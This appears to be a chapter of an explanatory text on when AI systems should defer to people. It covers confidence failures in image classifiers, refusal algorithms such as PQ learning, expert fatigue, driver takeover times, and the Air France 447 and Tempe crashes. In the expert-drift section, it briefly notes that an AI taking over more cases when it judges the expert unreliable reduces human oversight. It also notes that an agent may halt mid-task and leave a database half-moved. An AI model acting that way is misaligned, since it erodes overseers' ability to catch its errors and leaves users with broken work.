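In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in networks that classify satellite and aerial photographs. They trained a simple classifier on top of each of 16 existing image networks, then degraded the test photographs with artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clean photographs to 34% at the third level of cloud and 15% at the fifth, and almost every network became overconfident.

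In an analysis of 15 of the networks, 9.9% of test images met three conditions: the network was wrong, its confidence was above 90%, and the degradation had changed the network's internal representation of the image by more than the median amount. The figure was about 14% for networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images and 6% for those pretrained on ordinary photographs. The total share of confident errors is at least this high, because the count leaves out confident errors on images whose representation changed less.

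The researchers then tested whether declining to answer would help. They discarded each network's least confident 10% of answers and compared the accuracy of the rest with the original accuracy. Discarding answers at random would not change accuracy on average. On clean images, a perfect confidence ranking would raise accuracy from 84% to 93%, because all the discarded answers would be errors. As the degradation grew, the actual gain shrank towards zero. It became slightly negative for three of the pretrained networks under sensor noise, meaning that the discarded answers were right more often than the remaining ones.

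Low accuracy explains part of this decline. When a network is right only 15% of the time, discarding a tenth of its answers can't raise its accuracy above 16.7%, even if it ranks them perfectly. But the confidence ranking also got worse. A second measure calculates its shortfall from a perfect ranking across every rate of refusal. This shortfall was 0.038 on clean images and 0.187 at the third level of cloud. Motion blur reduced accuracy less, but the shortfall still rose from 0.045 to 0.148.

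Recalibrating with temperature scaling, fitted on clean images, barely changed calibration under cloud. Replacing the final classifier with a Gaussian process roughly halved the calibration error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images.

The study used artificially degraded images and no human participants. The researchers trained only the classifier on top of each network, so networks retrained from end to end might behave differently. Deferring to a person would not have helped with the most severely degraded images, because cloud covers the whole scene and the sensible response is to take another photograph.

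### Detecting unfamiliar cases separately

If confidence is unreliable on unfamiliar cases, a separate program could detect those cases and send them to a person, however confident the AI is. Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, propose this for decisions such as what price to offer a customer. Their detector learns the range of past cases and sends anything outside it to a person. They argue that people often adapt better to new situations, and cite evidence that people outperform algorithms at pricing quotes with unusual features. In the example of the new scanner, such a detector could send the case to a person despite the comparison of 90% with 85%.

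Lehmann and colleagues also favour basing deferral on something other than confidence, such as detectors that measure how far a case lies from the training cases in the network's internal representation. In their own results, though, the representations of networks pretrained on satellite images changed less under degradation, even though they lost just as much useful information. A detector would presumably get a weaker signal from these networks, which also made more confident errors.

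A detector can also raise too many alarms. Badea and colleagues' monitor did this in response to harmless changes to chest X-ray classifiers. After a change of scanner, a detector might flag every image and hand the whole workload back to the radiologist.

Examining cases one at a time can also miss problems that appear only across many cases. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with COVID-19. Scans of patients with a new disease may each look normal enough to pass, but stand out as a group. Similarly, a spammer who finds one image that a filter misreads can send it repeatedly. No copy looks stranger than the first, but a large batch would look suspicious.

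### Refusing cases with a guarantee

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an AI can limit its errors on new cases of any kind, even ones chosen by an opponent, if it can examine a batch of them and refuse some. They call their framework PQ learning, where P is the source of the training cases and Q is the source of the new ones. The AI receives n training cases with correct answers and n new cases without answers. It must then produce a classifier and a set of cases on which it will answer, so that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

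rej_P + err_Q ≤ ε

Here rej_P is the share of familiar cases that the AI refuses, and err_Q is the share of new cases that it answers wrongly. The user picks small values for ε and δ.

Suppose a blood test is used to tell whether people are healthy, and they are healthy when their result lies between two unknown limits. Everyone in the training data with a result from 4 to 6 was healthy, and everyone at 2 or below, or at 9 or above, was ill. The lower limit could be anywhere between 2 and 4, and the upper limit anywhere between 6 and 9. An AI that must always answer has to guess in these gaps, and a new hospital might have many patients there. An AI that refuses to answer in the gaps makes no errors.

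For more complicated problems, Goldwasser and colleagues designed an algorithm called Rejectron. It trains a classifier in the usual way, then looks for a rival classifier that gives the same answers on all the training cases but different answers on many of the new ones. The training data do not determine the answer where the two disagree, so the AI refuses those cases. The algorithm repeats the search until no rival disagrees on more than a share ε of the new cases.

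This limits errors because the true rule for telling healthy from ill also matches the classifier on every training case, so it is a possible rival. If the classifier were wrong on more than a share ε of the new cases it still answered, the true rule would have qualified as a rival and the search would not have stopped. The algorithm rarely refuses familiar cases because it never refuses a training case, and further cases from the same source resemble the training cases.

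The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The correct answer for a given case must stay the same, which excludes shifts like the one vaccination caused in predictions of COVID-19 deaths. The true rule must also be among the classifiers that the algorithm can consider. If even the best of them is wrong on a share η of cases, no method can guarantee a total of errors and refusals below the order of √η, or around 10% when η is 1%. The AI also needs a batch of new cases to examine, so the first patients may get their results before it has enough. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that discovering a new disease in hindsight would still be valuable.

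The guarantee also takes a great deal of data. Rejectron keeps the share of new cases answered wrongly below 2ε* and the share of familiar cases refused below ε*, where

ε* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n

and d, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the class of classifiers is. For a simple class with d = 10, and with n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, ε* is about 0.10. Even with 100,000 labelled cases and as many new ones, the theorem only promises at most 20% errors and 10% refusals. With d = 1,000, ε* is about 0.99 and the promise is empty. Results in practice may be much better than this worst case, but the data requirement is not just a weakness of the proof. For some problems, every method needs about four times as many cases to halve the total of errors and refusals.

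The theorem limits refusals of familiar cases, and says much less about new ones:

rej_Q ≤ rej_P + |P − Q|

The last term, the total variation distance, is 0 when new cases follow the same distribution as old ones and 1 when the two distributions do not overlap. If an AI refuses 5% of familiar cases and the distance is 0.3, it may refuse up to 35% of new ones. Zech and colleagues' network could tell two hospitals' X-rays apart almost perfectly, so the distance between those hospitals must be close to 1. An AI moved from one hospital to the other could therefore refuse nearly every image and still satisfy the theorem. Rejectron might refuse far fewer, since it checks for disagreement about the diagnosis rather than signs of the scanner, but this bound does not guarantee that.

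Refusals cause problems that the mathematics leaves out, such as the second trip that patients in the Thai clinics had to make. Refusals may also fall mostly on one group. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of software that guesses gender from faces and was trained mostly on light-skinned ones. They advise against using PQ learning in that case, and recommend collecting more varied training data or not using machine learning at all.

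*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) turned the idea of rival classifiers into a practical test. Rejectron handles only yes-or-no questions, has no safeguard against fitting noise, and repeats every training case about as many times as there are training cases, so 10,000 images become roughly 100 million. The paper's version, the Detectron, uses a weight instead of copies. It trains some rivals to disagree with the deployed classifier on a batch of new cases, and others to disagree with it on fresh cases from the original source. If the rivals can disagree more easily on the new batch, conditions have probably changed in a way that matters for the classifier.

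The Detectron outperformed earlier tests on images and tables of data, most clearly on small batches, some of only ten cases. It would suit a hospital that has just installed a scanner and wants to know quickly whether to switch the AI off. But it gives one result for the whole batch, so it does not replace a rule for individual patients. Like PQ learning, it assumes the correct answer for a given case stays the same.

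### When the expert changes

The deferral rule's other input, the expert's chance of being right, is also estimated from past records, but people's accuracy varies from hour to hour. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning.

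Mou and colleagues make the rule depend on time, so that the AI defers when

P_t(m = y | x) ≥ max P(y | x)

where P_t is the probability at time t. Suppose the AI is 88% likely to be right on an image. If the radiologist would be right 92% of the time at eight o'clock but 82% at noon, the AI should defer the image at eight and keep it at noon.

The researchers built two versions. One learns a separate deferral score for each position in a sequence, such as the tenth image of a session. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries information forward from case to case. Its inputs are the current image and whether the expert was right on the last deferred case with a known outcome. The researchers compared both with ordinary learning to defer, which ignores time.

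In the main test on everyday photographs, simulated experts followed the accuracy curves of three real people who had each labelled 200 pictures. The recurrent version raised the pair's accuracy from 90.4% to 93.7% with the first simulated expert, from 91.5% to 93.7% with the second, and from 93.9% to 94.8% with the third. When the researchers replayed the three people's actual answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the last was too small to distinguish from chance.

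Most of the benefit came from learning each person's usual pattern. Removing all feedback about recent answers reduced that benefit by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when an expert departed from the usual pattern, but it added only about 0.6 points even when one expert's accuracy temporarily dropped by 15 points.

On chest X-rays, the recurrent version raised average AUC from 0.792 to 0.836 for an expert modelled on general radiology, and from 0.774 to 0.806 for one modelled on an emergency department. These experts were also simulated. The researchers took the pattern of a working week from a study of radiology trainees, which measured how closely the trainees' draft reports matched the final versions. When they rescaled this pattern to a realistic range of accuracy, it varied too little to affect deferral decisions over the week, so they exaggerated the changes so that accuracy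 ranged from about 50% to 100%. Mou and colleagues describe this as a stress test, and it doesn't show whether tracking ordinary tiredness would help a real hospital.

The people in the photograph test were also unusual. Of 2,571 people, 18 had accuracy that fell by more than 10 points between the two halves of their session, and the researchers chose three of those 18. The simulated experts' accuracy also depended only on time, whereas a tired radiologist may still read easy images well and struggle mainly with hard ones.

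An AI that tracks the expert's accuracy learns whether she was right only on the cases it sends her. If it stops deferring because it estimates that she is tired, it cannot detect when she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring a case now and then to check.

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of check into an algorithm for experts who come and go and whose accuracy changes. The algorithm occasionally picks an option at random and learns only whether that option was right. Under certain assumptions, its total loss over T cases exceeds that of the best fixed rule of the same type by an amount that grows no faster than T^(2/3). At that rate, halving the average excess loss per case takes eight times as many cases. A hospital could tolerate some random referrals, but the algorithm as written can also pick a diagnosis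 at random, which a hospital could hardly accept.

Mou and colleagues also warn that if an AI takes over more cases when it rates the expert as unreliable, there will be less human oversight when the AI itself is wrong. The danger is greatest after conditions change. An overconfident AI paired with a tired radiologist would send her very few cases, even if both were doing badly.

### Agents that can stop and ask

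A language-model agent that edits code or manages files makes a long series of decisions, and it can stop at any of them to ask its user. The deferral rule also applies here if it includes a penalty for interrupting the user. Suppose an agent is 80% likely to pick the right folder to delete, the user is 99% likely to, and an interruption is as bad as a 5% chance of error. Asking is then worth 99% − 5% = 94%, which is more than 80%, so the agent should ask. A sensible rule would also weight errors by their consequences, since deleting the wrong folder does more harm than choosing a clumsy file name.

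The agent needs an estimate of its own chance of success, and the easiest one to get is the model's stated confidence. Michael and colleagues found too much confidence on hard tasks and too little on the easiest, so an agent that asked only when its stated confidence was low would tend to press on with hard tasks and interrupt its user over easy ones. But an agent may not act on the confidence it states. Researchers therefore have to measure separately how often agents stop to ask and whether they do so in the right cases, by comparing their questions with the points at which they would have gone wrong.

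Long tasks add another problem. If an agent is 95% likely to get each of 20 steps right, and the steps succeed or fail independently, its chance of getting them all right is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If it asked a person only when its confidence in a step fell below 90%, it would never ask.

Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, extend PQ learning to whole sequences of actions. Their learner receives full records of an expert acting in a training environment, such as a driver's steering on dry roads. It receives only the situations the expert went through in the new environment, such as dashcam footage without the steering. It picks one policy that matches the expert's recorded actions, along with a small set of rival policies that match them equally well. It then follows the chosen policy and stops when a rival would do something different.

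Goel and colleagues prove that the learner can do this while rarely stopping in the training environment and performing nearly as well as the expert in the new one until it stops. Applying Rejectron to each step separately would require an amount of data that grows with the square of the number of steps, a factor of 10,000 for a 100-step task. Judging the sequence as a whole removes this factor, provided that the total loss from mistakes does not grow with the length of the task.

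These guarantees count only the losses before the learner stops. In the paper's example, a self-driving car trained on dry roads meets a blizzard and pulls over safely. But a car that stopped steering at the first disagreement would meet the same guarantees, and so would an agent that stopped halfway through moving a company's database and left its user to work out which records it had already moved.

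## What happens when a person must take control at short notice?

A car at 120 km/h covers 33 metres every second. If its automation can no longer handle the situation while the driver is reading, she has to work out what is happening and start driving before the car reaches the problem. Her chances of doing this in time depend largely on how much warning she gets and whether she was supposed to be watching the road.

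SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to step in at any moment. At Level 3, the driver may do something else but must take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car can bring itself to a safe stop if nobody responds.

In a planned handover, such as one before a motorway exit on the programmed route, the car can give the driver minutes of notice. The car requests a takeover at short notice when it detects something it can't deal with, such as missing lane markings. In a silent failure, the car gives no signal, and the driver has to notice the problem herself, such as the car following the wrong line on the road.

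The time budget is the time between a takeover request and the moment by which the driver must have control. Takeover time is how long the driver needs to take control. Researchers usually measure it up to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking, often defined as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way.

### Hands first, understanding later

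A driver who is playing a game on a tablet has to notice the signal to take over, look at the road, understand the traffic, decide what to do, act, and then regain steady control of the car. These stages overlap, and she can start to act before she understands much.

In *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath timed the stages of taking control in a driving simulator with 60 people aged 20 to 76. Some drove manually, some supervised the automation, and others read articles or played Tetris on a tablet. After highly distracting drives, 90% of drivers had looked at the road within 3 to 4 seconds of the takeover request. Within 6 to 7 seconds, 90% had their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals, and within 7 to 8 seconds, 90% had switched off the automation. But it took 12 to 15 seconds for 90% to glance at both the mirror and the speedometer,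 so many were driving before they had checked what was behind them or how fast they were going.

Drivers can get their hands back on the wheel before they understand what is around them, because reaching for it is much the same movement in any traffic. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, cite experiments in which drivers took about the same time to get physically ready across different situations, perhaps because the response is close to a reflex. Understanding the traffic takes longer because drivers have to look in several directions and watch a car in the next lane for a moment to judge its speed.

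Although drivers in Kuehn and colleagues' automated groups checked their mirrors late, they braked as promptly as the manual drivers when something critical happened just after the request to take over, and they kept no less distance from the car in front. Heavily distracted drivers also drove somewhat more slowly afterwards. Poor awareness probably matters less when the right response is to brake behind the car ahead rather than change lanes.

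Drivers take even longer to stabilise the car. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) switched off the automation on a simulated motorway, either every six minutes or whenever a driver had looked away from the road for 10 seconds. Drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their position in the lane. At 70 mph, the speed limit on that motorway, a car covers more than a kilometre in that time. After about the first 10 seconds, drivers steered more steadily if the automation had switched off at regular intervals, so that they could expect it.

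Recordings from ordinary roads show that danger can also keep growing after the driver has responded. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with driver assistance. They examined 2,031 in which the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before.

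Braking does not increase the time to collision at once. If the gap is s and the closing speed is c, the time to collision starts to rise only when the car is slowing, relative to the vehicle ahead, by more than c²/s. With a gap of 40 metres and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the car must slow by more than 2.5 m/s², and a driver needs a moment to brake that hard. In takeovers with braking, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. Most of these drivers were not close to crashing. Across all takeovers with a vehicle ahead, the median lowest time to collision fell from 12.8 to 8.7 seconds.

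### What 129 experiments found

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments involving 4,556 participants in total. The experiments provided 520 average takeover times, one for each group or condition. They ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

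One of the researchers' three analyses compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, such as drivers with and without a phone in their hands. Because little else differed, these comparisons are the best evidence of cause and effect, but some rest on only four or five experiments.

They also looked for correlations across all 520 averages, which uses far more data but can mislead. For example, situations that required a complicated manoeuvre had shorter takeover times, probably because they were also more urgent. Finally, they fitted a linear mixed-effects model, which estimates the effects of several factors at once and allows for some experiments producing generally faster or slower times than others. The model's baseline takeover time was 2.15 seconds. This applies to a driver who is doing a visual task without holding anything and hears a takeover request in an urgent situation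 with no other traffic to consider.

| Factor | Added time, pairs within experiments | Added time, combined model |
|---|---|---|
| More time available | 1.35 s | 1.28 s |
| Holding a device | 1.33 s | 0.56 s |
| Request without a sound | 1.41 s | 0.51 s |
| First takeover, compared with the second | 1.00 s | not included |
| Other traffic | 0.49 s | 0.43 s |
| Visual task, hands free | 0.29 s | 0.20 s |

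The two sets of figures differ partly because the model expresses effects as percentages and its baseline is an urgent situation, in which all takeover times are short. Holding a device adds about 26% to the takeover time, which is 0.56 seconds in an urgent situation and nearly 0.9 seconds in a relaxed one. Compared with a purely visual request, vibration shortened takeover times as much as sound did.

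Drivers who have more time to take over take longer to do so, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that they use the time to check their mirrors or adjust their seat. A takeover may therefore be slow because the driver was careful, or fast because she was in danger. Similarly, older people react more slowly in simple tests but may choose to take over promptly, which may explain why the researchers found no consistent effect of age.

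Because experience affects takeover times, the times recorded in these experiments may differ from those on real roads. In 92 of the 129 experiments, the same people went through more than one condition, so many of the times come from drivers who had already had a takeover request that day. A driver on a real motorway might not have had one for months.

An average also hides the slow drivers, who are the most likely to crash. Times varied more in conditions with longer average times (a correlation of 0.82), so the average gives some idea of how slow the slowest drivers will be. But the averages exclude drivers who never responded. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn against using their results to estimate crash risk or set a safe time budget. Nearly all the experiments took place in simulators, and the direction of an effect is likely to carry over to real roads better than its size in seconds.

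The time to the first input also doesn't show how well the person then drives. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders in SAE Level 3* (2026) cites studies in which quick responses were associated with poorer steering or speed control. Experiments that gave drivers little time to take over have produced fast but hazardous responses, such as violent braking.

### Choosing a time budget

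Suppose a car at 120 km/h detects a blocked lane 10 seconds ahead, issues a takeover request and holds its speed until the driver takes control. A typical driver takes over in 2.7 seconds, the average in the 129 experiments. A slow driver takes 8 seconds, and roughly a tenth of Kuehn and colleagues' heavily distracted drivers took longer than that.

| | Typical driver | Slow driver |
|---|---|---|
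| Takes control after | 2.7 s | 8 s |
| Distance covered by then | 90 m | 267 m |
| Distance left | 243 m | 67 m |
| Steady braking needed to stop in time | 2.3 m/s² | 8.3 m/s² |

The typical driver can stop with firm but ordinary braking. The slow one needs an emergency stop close to the limit of what tyres can do on a dry road, and she has to begin it the moment she takes control. If v is the speed, B the time budget and T the takeover time, the braking needed is

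a = v / (2(B − T))

The risk therefore depends on the time left over, B − T. With a budget of 7 seconds, which is common in experiments, the typical driver must brake at 3.9 m/s², and the slow driver reaches the obstacle one second before she touches the brake.

Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles to find out how much time people should be given to take control. The recommendations in their main examples range from 5 to 15 seconds. The studies tested different people at different speeds and used different criteria for success. One study recommended 10 seconds, based mainly on safety and efficiency. In another, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15.

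Researchers who compared takeover studies recommend that the car predict how long the driver will need in the current situation and then add a buffer. In those studies, drivers took an average of 2.65 seconds to take over, and the recommended time budgets left an average buffer of 6 seconds. At 120 km/h, a driver with a 6-second buffer would have to brake at 2.8 m/s² to stop in time. In one experiment, 4 seconds was the shortest buffer that kept collisions below the target rate. At the same speed, that would require braking at 4.2 m/s².

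The 6-second figure deserves some caution because, in eight of the eleven examples listed in the review, the researchers recommended the longest time budget they had tested, or a longer one. Those experiments could show that 4 seconds was worse than 7, but not whether 12 would have been better.

Liang and colleagues also hypothesize, subject to experimental testing, that results will get worse if the time budget is much too long, because drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm. A driver's takeover time is also hard to predict. Sensors can detect whether her hands are on the wheel, but methods for judging her state of mind are still at an early stage.

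### When the car gives no signal

A time budget does not help if the car fails without issuing a takeover request. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) reports a simulator study of such failures. Twenty people supervised a car on a bend at about 18 mph. At some point in each 15-second trial, the steering began to drift, and they had to pull a lever behind the wheel to take control. Uncorrected, the drift would have taken the car out of its lane in about 2 to 20 seconds. In half the trials, people also had to listen for target letters in a stream of spoken letters.

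Drivers left the road in only 0.25% of trials. When the car drifted more slowly, they took longer to respond: for each extra second available, they used about 0.64 seconds before responding and kept 0.36 seconds as a safety margin. The listening task made them respond slightly later and steer less firmly. Most of the variation in response timing was within individual drivers rather than between them, so choosing quick drivers would remove only part of the risk.

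The researchers used these results to simulate failures on real roads. If a car stopped steering on a bend, with 2 seconds before it would leave its lane, the model predicted that an undistracted driver would fail to keep it in the lane 1.3% of the time, compared with 4.4% for a driver doing the listening task.

The experiment was unusually easy in some respects, because people knew that failures were coming, had their eyes on the road and met no traffic. Mole and colleagues therefore added one second to the response time, about the difference Zhang and colleagues had found between a first and a second takeover. With that delay, they estimated that more than 75% of failures would end outside the lane, both on a typical rural bend at 60 mph and on a motorway bend at 70 mph. This is an extrapolation from a small sample, and the simulator lacked the motion and sound that might alert a driver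 in a real car, but it shows that drivers have little time to spare.

Watching the road may not be enough either. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) describes three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front pulled out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. The researchers had explained the system's limits, and reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers crashed while looking at the object. They saw it but did not understand that they needed to act, presumably because the car had handled everything else until then.

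The supervising driver can also be wrong about what the car has detected. Wang and Zhou reviewed 323 takeovers in which a car was rapidly closing on the vehicle ahead. In about 30% of them, the vehicle ahead was visible on video but was missing from the car's recorded signals, appeared in them late or did not match them. The recordings do not show which part of the system was responsible, and drivers cannot see these signals.

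### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, reconstructed the flight's last minutes from the flight recorders in its final report (2012). The aircraft's automation was conventional software, not machine learning, but any automated system can produce the same kind of handover.

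**About 02:02 UTC.** The captain left the cockpit to rest. Two co-pilots remained, and the aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet.

Ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the readings no longer agreed. At 02:10:05, the autopilot disconnected with an alarm, followed by the automatic thrust control. The flight controls also switched to a mode that no longer prevented a stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. One co-pilot took the controls almost at once. As he corrected a roll to the right, he pulled the nose up, and the aircraft began to climb steeply and lose speed.

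At 02:10:16, the other co-pilot said they had lost the speed readings. He told his colleague to watch his speed and descend. The plane then climbed more slowly, but its nose stayed too high.

At 02:10:51, the stall warning, which had sounded briefly at the start, came on again and continued for 54 seconds. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but the co-pilot flying applied full thrust and kept pulling back on the stick. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then began to fall.

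The captain returned at 02:11:42. The aircraft was soon falling at about 10,000 feet a minute with its nose still up. Around this time the stall warning stopped, because the measured airspeed was so low that the computers rejected the readings. When the co-pilot later lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the readings became valid and the warning came back.

**02:14:28.** The recording ended as the aircraft hit the sea. Everyone on board died.

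This was a fast response as measured by takeover time. The crew then had 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning, several times as long as participants get in most driving experiments, but they did not understand the situation. The aircraft had been flying normally when the autopilot disconnected, and the icing disturbed the speed readings for only about a minute. The standard procedure was to set a known nose angle and a known thrust and wait.

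The crew still had working displays of nose angle, altitude and engine thrust, which gave them some of the information they needed. But they received no message that the airspeed readings disagreed, and had to infer this from a series of other messages. The flight director, a pair of guidance bars on each pilot's display, disappeared and reappeared several times, and at some moments the bars indicated that the nose should go up. Neither co-pilot had received training in flying this aircraft manually at high altitude, or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed at that height.

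The designers and training authorities had assumed that a crew would quickly recognise unreliable airspeed and carry out the procedure from memory. The BEA concluded that the crew's surprise when the autopilot disconnected undermined that assumption. Bainbridge had warned in 1983 that automation takes away the practice people need to take over suddenly.

### The Tempe crash

Unlike the crew of Air France 447, who had an alarm but no clear explanation, the lone operator of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, had no alarm until it was too late to act on it. On the night of 18 March 2018, the car was driving itself along a wide road while she sat behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and step in if the system made a mistake. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing.

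The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published the sequence in its accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the system classes her as a vehicle. The car is doing 44 mph. |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The system switches repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other". |
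| 2.6 | It classes her as a bicycle. |
| 1.5 | It classes her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her. |
| 1.2 | It classes her as a bicycle again, now fully in the car's path. Steering around her is no longer possible, and a one-second delay on emergency action begins. |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, a warning sounds and the car begins to slow. |
| 0.02 | The operator takes hold of the wheel, which switches the system off. |

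The car hit the woman at 39 mph and killed her. The operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

At 44 mph, a car covers about 110 metres in 5.6 seconds, so the sensors had detected the woman in good time. But each time the system changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions, losing the evidence that she was moving across the road. Its software also did not allow for people walking across the road away from a pedestrian crossing. By the time the warning sounded, the car was less than 4 metres from her.

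The operator could not have learned any of this from the car. Until the last fifth of a second before the crash, she could only have seen the danger by watching the road, but she looked down for about five of the last six seconds while a television programme was streaming on her phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

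Uber's design relied on that attention. Its developers had added the one-second delay to keep the car from braking violently for false alarms, and they counted on the operator to handle real emergencies during that second. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the test system was driving, and some months earlier it had cut the crew from two operators to one. The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor assessment of safety risks, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency, which is the tendency to watch a reliable system less closely.

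Even an operator who looked up when the warning sounded would have found it hard to take over. The fastest average takeover time in the 129 experiments was 0.69 seconds, more than three times as long as she had. The warning left no usable time to respond, so this was in effect a silent failure.

### Rules, investigations and remote help

UN Regulation No. 157 sets a minimum warning time for Level 3 cars that keep their lane automatically on motorways. It came into force in 2021 for speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h in 2023. After asking the driver to take over, the car must keep driving and make the warning more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car must slow down and stop by itself, but it normally may not begin this stop until at least 10 seconds after the request. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve without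 waiting for the driver.

At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in 10 seconds. Kuehn and colleagues used the same 10-second limit in their simulator, and some drivers failed to take over before the car stopped itself. It took 12 to 15 seconds for 90% of their distracted drivers to check the mirror and speedometer. The rule is safer than its time limit alone suggests, because the car stops itself if the driver doesn't take over in time. But the rule can't ensure that a driver who responds after 5 seconds has understood the traffic.

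No such period applies at Level 2, where the driver is supposed to be watching already. In January 2025 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, stepped up an investigation of Ford's hands-free system, BlueCruise, after fatal night-time collisions with stationary vehicles. NHTSA noted that, to avoid false alarms, the system was designed not to respond to stationary objects when the car was travelling at 62 mph or above. A driver who had watched it follow moving traffic for an hour would have had little reason to expect this.

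In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that their Full Self-Driving system, which requires supervision, had run red lights and entered the wrong lane. The agency set out to determine, among other things, how much warning drivers had and whether they had enough time to respond. A driver supervising a car as it approaches a red light has to judge whether it will stop. If she waits until she is sure it won't, she may have only a second or two left.

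Driverless taxis have nobody at the wheel to take over. Waymo, the largest US operator, described its alternative in *Fleet response* (2024). When a car meets something ambiguous, such as an unusual road closure, it can send a question to a person at a remote centre, who looks through its cameras and answers or suggests a path. The car's software keeps driving throughout and may reject the suggestion.

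This is closer to a deferral than to a takeover, because the AI passes on one decision and keeps driving. It removes most of the time pressure if the car can wait somewhere safe. It does not help with silent failures, in which the car sends no question.

Remote help also depends on cars not all needing it at once. Suppose each of 1,000 cars asks one question every two hours, and each answer takes a minute. On average, this keeps about eight people busy. If something makes every car ask every six minutes, the fleet needs about 167 people.

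On 20 December 2025, a power cut put many of San Francisco's traffic lights out. Waymo's cars could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo later reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a surge of these requests created a backlog. Some cars stood still in the road while they waited for an answer, which added to the traffic jams, and Waymo suspended its service in the city.

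## Why do people miss machine errors even when they are checking?

A radiologist who checks an AI's reports before they go out has far more time than a driver who must suddenly take the wheel, and she knows that checking is her job, but she still misses errors. She may look less closely because the AI has been right all week. She may notice something odd and believe the AI anyway, or shift her own answer towards the AI's. Because nearly all the reports are correct, she may want strong evidence before she objects to one. These causes usually occur together, so researchers have had to design experiments to separate them.

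### A reliable machine gets less attention

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied complacency in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Volunteers using a simulated cockpit steered, managed fuel and monitored an automatic system that was supposed to deal with faults in the engine gauges. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and alternated between high and low for others. The first group noticed only about a third of the faults that the automation missed, while the second noticed about 80%.

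The faults were easy enough to see, since volunteers who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly all of them. When people had other tasks, the automation's steady record led them to turn their attention elsewhere, which is sensible until the automation fails. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which similarly found that people made more errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

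A few correct answers may be enough to build trust in a machine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. All the radiologists saw the 10 correct suggestions first, so it's unclear from the experiment how much those suggestions affected the results.

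### Not looking, or not believing

Automation bias also occurs when people have only one task, such as reading an X-ray. In a 1992 study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, pilots in a simulated engine fire received instructions from an automated checklist to shut down the wrong engine, although other instruments showed which one was burning. Of the pilots who used this checklist, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those who used a traditional checklist.

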